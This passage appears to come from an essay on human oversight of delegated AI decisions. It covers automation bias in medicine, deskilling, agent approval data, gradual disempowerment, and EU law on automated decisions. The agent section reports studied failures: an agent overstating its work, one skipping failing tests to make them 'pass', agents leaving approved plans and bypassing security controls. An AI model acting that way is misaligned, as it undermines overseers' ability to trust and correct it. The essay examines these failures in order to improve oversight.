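A machine can also mislead people by giving no warning. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that readers treat the absence of a warning as reassurance.

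Telling people to distrust machines may not solve this. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. People can also reject good advice. In a trial that gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, the median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, though the trial didn't test this. If they did, they would have done better by overriding GPT-4 less often.

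Buijsman and colleagues trace both kinds of mistake to missing failure signals. A broken shovel looks and feels broken. A radiologist who sees that a patient isn't holding his breath during an MRI scan knows that this will spoil the image and pauses the scan. But an AI system's wrong answers usually look just like its right ones, so users have trouble deciding when to rely on the system and when to question it, which Buijsman and colleagues call a "meta-decision". Meta-autonomy is supposed to protect this same choice, which users face again with each output.

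Having a system report its confidence or explain its answers has not worked well as a remedy so far. Small changes to an image can make a system give an absurd answer with high confidence. In the tests that Buijsman and colleagues cite, people who saw explanations were no better at rejecting wrong outputs or accepting right ones.

Buijsman and colleagues instead propose "defeaters", meaning information that gives the user a reason to doubt a particular output. For example, software could warn a doctor that a patient is unlike those in the training data, or that a vet prescribed the painkillers on the patient's record. This is promising because the doctor learns when to look more closely, not just that machines make mistakes. They acknowledge that evidence for this approach is still lacking.

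Warnings can fail as well. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program to alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated the program. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and so can't judge how well a program works overall. Researchers had to compare the alerts with what happened to thousands of patients to find that out.

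### Agents that do something else

An agent's decisions are harder to notice because a user who delegates a many-step task doesn't see most of the steps. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied cases in which an agent carried out a task in ways its user didn't expect, excluding simple inability such as failing to solve a coding problem. From 163,487 Reddit posts, they identified 4,367 that described at least one such failure, and sorted the failures into 23 kinds.

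One agent reported updating 15 files when it had updated 14. Another was asked to make failing tests pass and marked them to be skipped instead. Other agents departed from a plan the user had approved, or took serious steps without asking. The largest category, at 15.4% of the failures, was agents that kept running without making progress. One of these apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

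The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. Users rated the kinds they considered more severe as harder to notice. For example, constant flattery is irritating but obvious, while an agent may bypass a security control where nobody is looking. Users who had experienced a failure considered it easier to notice than users who hadn't, which gives some support for training people with realistic examples.

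Only 36 of the 73 users could describe a specific failure when first asked. Nobody mentioned flattery or excessive apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of this behavior said they had experienced it. Remembering no problems after a year with an agent is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

Participants rated how noticeable they thought a failure would be, but nobody tested whether they noticed one. Most of them were professionals who work with software or do research. Failures are probably harder to notice than the ratings indicate, because a failure that no user ever noticed can't appear on Reddit.

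One Reddit user who watched an agent closely found that the work took several times longer than doing it alone. Watching this closely is worth the effort mainly while someone is learning what an agent gets wrong.

### Keeping the skill to decide

A person who notices a mistake in time still needs the skill to know what to do instead. The best-known evidence that AI erodes such skills comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a specialist searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection with those done in the three months after.

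| Colonoscopies without AI | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| Number in which the doctor found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that all 19 specialists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. According to Scientific American, they think continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians less motivated and focused.

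The study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, so it can't establish that AI caused the drop. For example, if doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection fell more at centres that had started with higher rates. That could mean good doctors have more skill to lose, but chance would produce the same pattern, because a centre with an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

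A Norwegian trial of 13 doctors found no such loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
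|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. But the trial could easily have missed a modest loss, because three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase. They had also gained up to two years of practice by then, which could have hidden a decline.

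Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI, which would reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when their unassisted work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had got used to help and were searching less carefully without it. A temporary effect would be less of a problem for doctors' careers than for overrides, because a doctor has to take over on the day the machine fails.

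Even if AI did cause the drop, patients as a group may still be better off. In a separate randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If a clinic's rate rises 14 points when it uses AI and falls 6 points when it doesn't, the clinic will find more adenomas than before as long as it uses AI in over 30% of its colonoscopies. The figures come from different hospitals, so this is only a rough illustration. Patients examined without AI would be worse off, and that would include every patient if the AI failed.

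Some deskilling is harmless. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, which most adults do less well because they have calculators. Calculators almost never fail, and serious failures are easy to spot. But AI systems are less reliable and their errors are harder to see, so their users need to keep more of the skill. Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people in high-risk jobs regularly do the task without AI, as pilots must keep up their own skills. They know of no studies of whether this works for AI.

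People who delegate decisions to a machine can lose confidence as well as skill. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors who had relied on AI became less sure that they could diagnose patients themselves. A doctor who has kept all her skill but no longer trusts it will be slow to reject the machine's advice, and a test of her skill would not reveal the problem.

### When a person's standards have moved

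An override can fail even when all four needs are met, because the machine may have changed the standards the person uses to judge it. In a study by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society with the help of a writing assistant that the researchers had biased one way or the other. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards tended to reflect the bias. Only 10% of participants noticed the bias when it agreed with their views, and 30% when it didn't.

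Buijsman and colleagues suspect that such shifts in values build up over years of use. They argue that a shift can be authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise she can't ask whether it fits with who she is. They also think a shift in values is harder to repair than the loss of a skill like trip planning, which she can regain with practice, because someone who has come to value speed over everything else sees nothing to correct.

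The evidence for this long-term effect is thin. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinion on only one subject, shortly after the task. But an assistant differs from the friends and teachers who also shape people's opinions, because a single assistant may influence millions of people in the same direction, and people ask it for help when they are least sure what they think.

Buijsman and colleagues propose "positive friction", small interruptions that make a user stop and reflect. For example, a traveller could write down what she wants from her trips before she starts using an agent, and once a year the agent could show her that list next to what it had booked. If she had asked for quiet places and it was now booking airport hotels, she could decide whether she had changed her mind on her own or under the agent's influence.

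### Who sets the level of automation

Designers can also let the division of work between person and machine vary. In *adaptable* automation, the person sets how much the machine does. In *adaptive* automation, the machine adjusts this itself, for example by taking over more when the person is busy and handing decisions back when its confidence is low.

Adaptable automation fits meta-autonomy better because the user chooses who decides. But it relies on the user to notice that the setting is wrong, and they may never look at it again. Adaptive automation can step in when the user hasn't noticed, but then the machine chooses which decisions the user makes. One compromise would let an agent hand back decisions at any time but take on more only with the user's permission. A traveller's agent that normally books anything under $300 could then ask about an odd $200 fare, but it couldn't raise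 its own limit to $400.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that developers can choose how independently an agent works regardless of how capable it is. The essay distinguishes five roles for the user.

| User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | helps on request | she directs all the work |
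| Collaborator | shares the planning and the work | she can edit its work or take over at any time |
| Consultant | leads, and asks for her views | she can pause it and request changes, but not take over directly |
| Approver | works alone unless it gets stuck or needs consent | she can approve or refuse what it brings to her |
| Observer | does everything itself | she can read its logs and use an emergency off switch |

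An observer can end the delegation but can't correct what the agent does. If her agent has booked flights and is about to book a hotel in the wrong town, she can only stop it, which leaves her with flights but no hotel. A collaborator could change the town. Both can override the agent in principle, so a weak reading of the decide-to-delegate model doesn't distinguish between them. The essay suggests the risks of agents that leave their users as observers may exceed the benefits in most cases, but it doesn't rule such agents out, because human intervention sometimes makes the result worse.

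An approver seems safer than an observer because nothing important happens without her consent, but she may end up approving everything. Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, suggest that this is a serious problem. The essay raises the question of how designers could prevent it.

### How people supervise agents in practice

By default, Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.

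Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking every step to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, and good supervisors treat trusted employees the same way. But experienced users may also set harder tasks, which give them more to interrupt, and people who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session. The figures also leave out the occasions when a user should have interrupted and didn't.

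*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later experiment that tested this directly. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

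The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people are at work. The company also had an interest in the result, because it was introducing an alternative to manual approval. Still, Bainbridge's account would predict the decline over a session, and the testers had everything an override formally needs: the authority to refuse, as much time as they wanted, and the dangerous command in front of them.

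People pay more attention to larger questions. In ordinary use they approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Most single actions are harmless, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, they are a reason to ask people fewer, larger questions. An agent that asks a traveller to approve its plan for a week in Italy will probably get a more considered answer than one that asks her to approve each of 60 clicks.

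Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second program review each action and block those that look destructive or irreversible. In the experiment it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers caught only six that it missed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the total to 943. If the program blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which is a form of adaptive automation. The user can also switch modes, so the system is adaptable too.

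These results make it hard to defend requiring approval for every action as a safeguard. But the second program missed 116 dangerous commands, and a user who has stopped reading requests is unlikely to notice what it misses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Their attention is more useful there than spread over hundreds of routine commands.

Designers can also keep people in practice by having them do a task independently of the machine instead of correcting its output. In a Swedish study of breast screening that Buijsman and colleagues describe, one radiologist and one AI system read each mammogram independently, and either could refer the woman for more tests. This pairing found more cancers than the usual two radiologists and took less work. The radiologist didn't see the AI's answer first, so she had to examine every image as carefully as before. The arrangement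 suits tasks that a person and a machine can do separately, and it saves less effort than full delegation.

### When everyone delegates

A group can lose the power to take back a delegated decision even when each member can still take back her own. Suppose ten engineers each check the drawings for a bridge, and each has a 0.3 chance of catching a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so at least one catches it about 97% of the time.

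Now suppose the engineers begin to rely on a program that checks drawings, and this cuts each engineer's chance of catching the error to 0.05. The table shows how often at least one of the ten engineers catches an error the program missed.

| Engineers who rely on the program | Chance that someone catches the error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 9 | 56% |
| 10 | 40% |

The first engineer to rely on the program lowers the group's chance of catching an error by 1 percentage point, and the last lowers it by 16. Each of the early ones can reasonably think her checking hardly matters, because up to nine others are still looking. The group ends up with an arrangement that nobody chose, in which most of these errors get through.

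The program catches errors too. If its misses are unrelated to the engineers', ten reliant engineers and the program together do as well as ten practised engineers alone once the program catches about 95% of errors. A program better than that would make the bridge safer. But the 40% figure is probably too high, because engineers who trust the same program will tend to overlook the same things. If all ten missed the same errors, they would be no better than one engineer, and the chance of their catching an error would be 5%.

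In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that society as a whole faces a similar risk. People could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small steps, even without a sudden leap in AI or a hostile machine. Companies would replace workers and then managers because machines did the job better. AI would produce a growing share of what people read and watch. Governments would come to depend on AI systems more than on citizens. Each step would follow from "current trends and incentives", and together the steps could be irreversible.

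On this view, people lose the power to override machines because they lose the leverage behind it. Strikes work because employers need their workers. If machines do the work, people keep the right to strike, but striking no longer hurts the employer. Each person might still be able to switch off her own agent, but doing so would put her at too great a disadvantage unless everyone else did the same.

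Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that Kulveit and colleagues leave out how societies behave. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the negative feedback that would slow it down as people interpret what is happening to them, form movements, and fight over it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. A society that slid into powerlessness without serious opposition would be historically unusual.

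This is a good objection to treating the decline as inevitable, but it is less reassuring, because Jedlička also lists mechanisms that can lock a society into a path and expects that the conflict over AI may itself be among the worst disruptions. Opposition can come too late or fail. Kulveit and colleagues don't consider the outcome inevitable either, since they call for regulation, international coordination and ways to strengthen human influence. By warning about the decline, they are trying to produce the kind of negative feedback that Jedlička finds missing.

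The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether people will notice a problem in time and still be able to act. In the engineers' case, the firm might stop using the program after a bridge cracked. If only five engineers relied on the program by then, the other five could check the drawings while their colleagues got back into practice. But if the last engineer had stopped checking drawings ten years earlier, the firm would still have the right to take the decision back but would have nobody able to make it.

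## Who makes the choice to delegate and who answers for it

Suppose an engineering firm chooses a program to check its drawings for a bridge. Some of its engineers may have doubts about the program, and the people who will drive over the bridge have no say. Prunkl asks whether the "humans" in the decide-to-delegate model are users, operators, citizens or everyone, and so which of them should have the power to choose. The answer also matters for deciding who should explain a crack in the bridge.

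### One loan and four parties

Suppose a lender's officers used to decide who got a loan. The lender then buys a system that scores applicants and refuses everyone below a threshold, and the lender has an officer sign the refusals.

| | What they chose | What they can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | to apply for a loan | her application |
| Loan officer | to keep his job | a single refusal, if the lender lets him |
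| Lender | to automate, and where to set the threshold | the whole arrangement |
| Public | representatives who allow such systems | the permission, by changing the law |

Only the lender delegated in the full sense, because it handed over a decision that it had the power to make and can take back. If "humans" in the model means operators, the lender only needs to be able to switch the system off. If it means users, the loan officer needs real power to overrule the score. If it means citizens, a legislature must be able to limit or ban such systems. If it means everyone, the applicant should be able to ask for a human decision, so the lender has to keep officers who can still assess a loan.

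These demands can conflict. An officer who is allowed to ignore every score can undo the lender's choice to automate. A ban would also disappoint applicants who prefer the machine, perhaps because they expect the local officer to be prejudiced.

Floridi and colleagues recognize part of the problem when they write that people don't have an equal capacity to decide what to delegate. They ask whether "we" are the patient who receives AI as a treatment or the doctor who prescribes it. They answer that we could be either, but that a small fraction of humanity designs the technology that changes everyone else's life. In the loan case, the lender is the doctor and the applicant is the patient. But a patient can refuse a treatment and look for another, while an applicant who refuses the score may get no loan.

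But the lending decision was always the lender's, so automation didn't take it away from the applicant. The officers never asked her permission to judge her either. Meta-autonomy therefore can't entitle her to make the decision. At most, she can claim some say in how the lender judges her and a way to challenge the result.

### What data protection law gives the applicant

Unlike the guidelines that use the idea of meta-autonomy, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights they can enforce. Article 22, which has applied since 2018, gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

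Under Article 22's three exceptions, a lender may automate the decision if automation is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on her consent, she can still explain her position, contest the decision, and have one of the lender's employees intervene.

The GDPR's consent exception is a legal form of meta-autonomy, because the applicant starts with protection from a purely automated decision and can choose to give it up. She can also withdraw her consent later, although this doesn't undo what the lender has already done with her data.

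Her choice may still mean little. If every lender she can afford asks for the same consent, she is hardly freer than Hofmann's residents, who could get public benefits only through an AI system. A lender doesn't need her consent if it can show that automation is necessary for the contract. The scoring system also serves the lender, so she isn't delegating to it the way Sarah delegates her shopping to John. She is agreeing to be judged by it, and if she later asks for a human decision, an employee of the lender makes it.

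The word "solely" is also a difficulty, because a lender could say that the officer who signed a refusal made the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A woman refused by a lender asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the details, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

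The Court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to give someone a loan. Otherwise, neither company might have had to explain the decision to the applicant, because the company that calculated the score could have denied making a decision and the lender couldn't have explained how the score worked. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a company can break the rule even if nobody has invoked it. The ruling doesn't settle how much reliance is "strong". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score clearly relies on it strongly, but one that treats it as one of ten factors may not.

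The European Commission has since proposed changing Article 22, as part of a proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend the GDPR and other digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* then reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. Under a prohibition, the lender has to show that an exception applies. If the law permitted automated decisions under certain conditions, the applicant would probably have to find out that the lender had broken one of them.

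### What the AI Act gives the overseer

The EU's AI Act gives human overseers the power to overrule high-risk AI systems, including those used for credit assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, the "deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseers and must give them the necessary training, authority and support.

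In the loan case, the law therefore lets the lender choose the officer and gives the officer the power to override the system. Article 14 doesn't require the officer to approve each decision, because it requires human confirmation, normally by two people, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces.

The lender must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system on her. Before first using the system, it must assess the risks to people's fundamental rights, describe how they can complain, and report the results to a public authority. If it uses a high-risk system in its own workplace, it must inform the affected workers and their representatives. These provisions give applicants and workers information they need to object, but don't require the lender to ask whether they want the system.

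None of these duties binds the lender yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, postponed them. The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), less than a week before the original deadline.

| | Before the 2026 amendments | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 applies to credit assessment | from 2 August 2026 | from 2 December 2027 |
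| Article 14 applies to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | from 2 August 2027 | from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | companies must ensure a sufficient level | companies must take measures to support it |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new texts and shows that the wording of Article 14 has not changed. The weaker duty on staff knowledge matters less for the officer because the separate requirement to train overseers remains.

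The high-risk requirements will cover a system that was in use before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that installs its system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes may therefore never have to comply with Article 14. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. Until the requirements apply, the officer's power to override the system depends largely on his employer, and the applicant relies on the GDPR.

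### Workers who didn't choose the system

The lender can delegate the officer's work without his agreement. *A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026) offers a theory of how workers like him try to keep personal control. The theory starts from whether a worker's wish to delegate to AI matches what the workplace encourages or allows. It describes four ways of adapting, which combine what psychologists call primary control (changing the situation) and secondary control (changing oneself to fit it).

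For example, an officer who distrusts the system might persuade his manager to let him phone borderline applicants, which is primary control. Or he might come to see explaining refusals as the skilled part of his job, which is secondary control. The model also covers workers who want to delegate but are not allowed to. An officer who wants a program to write his letters loses some meta-autonomy if the lender forbids it.

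The theory explains why two officers with the same system may feel differently about it, but it doesn't show how common each response is. Secondary control also makes it harder to measure meta-autonomy by asking workers whether they feel in control. The officer who has learned to enjoy explaining refusals may say yes, even though he has no more power over the refusals than before.

In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 about what they expected from AI agents that could coordinate referrals, write documentation or arrange discharges. Participants were more comfortable delegating administrative work than clinical work that involves risk or judgement.

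Physicians and nurses both expected to remain responsible for what the agents did. One physician said that if something went wrong, "in the end it's still me who is responsible". A nurse pointed out that "the patient isn't going to talk to the AI about it". Physicians talked more about accountability for bad outcomes, while nurses stressed noticing mistakes and stepping in. Several participants expected supervising the agents to become a separate task, and one nurse worried about being unable to relax after work because the agent would keep running.

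The clinicians interviewed didn't expect delegating a task to an AI agent to free them from answering for it. Some feared they would also lose control of their own work and have to answer for decisions they could no longer influence. Others thought their role would change without becoming less autonomous. Who is right will depend partly on whether hospitals let clinicians decide what the agents may do. The interviews can't show how hospitals will divide responsibility, because they mostly record expectations, and all the participants had volunteered and heard the same briefing about AI agents beforehand.

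### Tracing responsibility to the decision to delegate

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) gives the example of Jacinta, who lets her self-driving car take her to the supermarket. Shadows from trees delay the sensors' detection of a child in the road, the car alerts Jacinta to take over too late for her to react, and it injures the child. Some philosophers see a "responsibility gap" in such cases, because people are normally responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and nobody controlled or foresaw this harm.

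Porter closes the gap by tracing responsibility back to the decision to delegate. A drunk driver who hits a child may have little control at that moment, but she is responsible because she chose to drink and drive. People who delegate also choose to give up control. Porter identifies three groups who take part in that choice: users, who hand over the task; regulators, who approve the system; and developers, who set the limits on what it can do.

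Porter argues that a person who delegates to a machine must answer for the harm it does as if she had caused it herself, because the machine takes her place and acts with her authority. Delegating therefore differs from just starting something, which doesn't make a person responsible for everything that follows. Someone who organises a cricket match, for example, isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

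One sense of responsibility that Kuflik distinguishes is answering for a harm, which means having to justify the decision that led to it. Whether the person also deserves blame depends on her justification. According to Porter, people who delegate escape blame only if they weren't negligent, considered moral questions such as who bears the risk, and had a purpose good enough to justify that risk. Getting vital supplies to a remote area could justify it, but a convenient trip to the supermarket probably wouldn't.

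The requirement of a good purpose seems too strict. If Jacinta had carefully driven herself to the supermarket and hit the child because of the same shadows, few people would blame her, even though her purpose would have been the same. If the car drives more safely than she does, she lowered the risk to children by delegating, yet Porter's test makes her easier to blame. Porter defends the test by arguing that machines can fail in surprising ways that a human driver wouldn't, and that their users have little control over them. Those are good reasons to compare the risks carefully before delegating, but they don't justify requiring a good purpose.

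Porter's account of who must answer is more convincing and fits the loan case well. The lender's managers, the developers and the regulators took part in the decision to automate, so they should have to justify wrongful refusals. The applicant shouldn't have to, even if she consented, because the system doesn't act on her behalf. The officer shouldn't have to justify the decision to automate either if he had no part in it. Porter notes that a machine sometimes replaces someone other than the person who delegates, as when a lifting robot does the work of a care home's staff.

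This makes it harder to use machines as scapegoats in the way Chiodo describes. Porter suggests that regulators, developers and organisations that use such systems could have to name the people who made the final decisions and document their reasons.

People can be compensated for harm before anyone proves who was to blame. Porter compares delegation to vicarious liability, the legal rule that makes employers pay for certain harms their employees cause at work. One justification for the rule is that whoever seeks a gain should bear the cost of its risks. Floridi and colleagues propose help for people harmed by AI, including an AI ombudsperson, a guided complaints process, and compulsory liability insurance for some kinds of AI. An applicant who lost a house because of a wrongful refusal would probably care more about such help than about exactly how blame is divided.

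### When someone without control takes the blame

In practice, when an automated system fails, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest, even if she could barely control the system. Such a person is called a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the robotics professor David Abbink warns that companies automate what they can and leave users to deal with whatever the system can't handle.

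The interview opens with Jeremy Banner, who died in Florida in 2019 when his Tesla drove under a truck's trailer. He had turned on Autopilot only ten seconds before the truck pulled out. Abbink argues that people should be responsible for a system in proportion to their ability and authority to control it, so a driver who has no time to take over isn't responsible for the crash. But in simulation studies by Abbink's group, people still held the driver responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable.

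This conflicts with Porter's view, since Porter doesn't accept a lack of control as an excuse from someone who chose to give it up. The conflict shrinks if we separate the driver's decision to turn the system on from his failure to brake. It's fair to ask why he turned it on and whether he knew its limits, but not why he failed to brake when he didn't have the second or two he needed. Even the first question is fair only if the manufacturer described those limits honestly.

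The loan officer has a stronger excuse because he didn't turn the system on. Suppose it refuses 1,000 applicants a year, 50 of them wrongly. The lender gives him time to review one refusal in five, chosen at random, but requires him to sign all 1,000. On average, he sees 10 of the 50 mistakes. If he catches half of those, 45 wrongful refusals go out with his signature.

He may have to explain the 5 that he reviewed and missed. The other 40 got through because the lender gave him too little time, and its managers should answer for that. To avoid this, a lender could pay for more reviews or choose them better, for example by sending him the applicants closest to the threshold. Article 26 should help him once it applies, because it requires the lender to give overseers authority and support. But it doesn't specify how much time per file counts as support, and an overseer's practical ability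 to intervene depends heavily on such details.

### What the public can settle

Neither the applicant nor the officer can change these arrangements alone. Floridi and colleagues propose a public assessment of what people shouldn't delegate to AI. To support it, they recommend funding structured consultation and research on public opinion. These could include polls, focus groups, simulated dilemmas and laboratory experiments. They want this work to measure public opinion and also lead to rules that the public has helped write.

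Public deliberation can address effects on people who never delegated anything. For example, a lender and its software supplier might both accept a score that uses applicants' shopping habits, but applicants may consider this unfair. An agreement between the two companies can't settle whether it is unfair, because the applicants, who have the strongest objection, aren't part of it.

It can also protect an option that individual choices would eliminate. Suppose 3,000 people a year apply to a lender, and keeping officers who can assess them costs €90,000, or €30 per applicant. The lender introduces a cheaper automated service, and 2,700 people choose it. If the officers still cost the same, the other 300 must now pay €300 each. Most of them will probably give up and accept the automated service, and soon nobody will be able to choose a human decision, even though every applicant chose freely.

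A law could require lenders to keep the human service and spread its cost over all applicants. The 2,700 would then pay €30 each for something they don't use, so the law would override their preference to some extent. Whether that is worth it depends on how much a society values having the option, which an applicant's choice between two prices doesn't measure.

Deliberation can't establish whether the system makes more mistakes than the officers, which takes testing, or whether a particular applicant would rather have a machine decide. A majority may also choose badly for a minority. Most borrowers expect to get their loans and may vote for a cheaper system that wrongly refuses a few others. Porter argues that those who deploy a system should hear from the people who bear its risks. Here, those people include applicants who have been refused credit, whom a survey of the lender's customers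 could easily miss.
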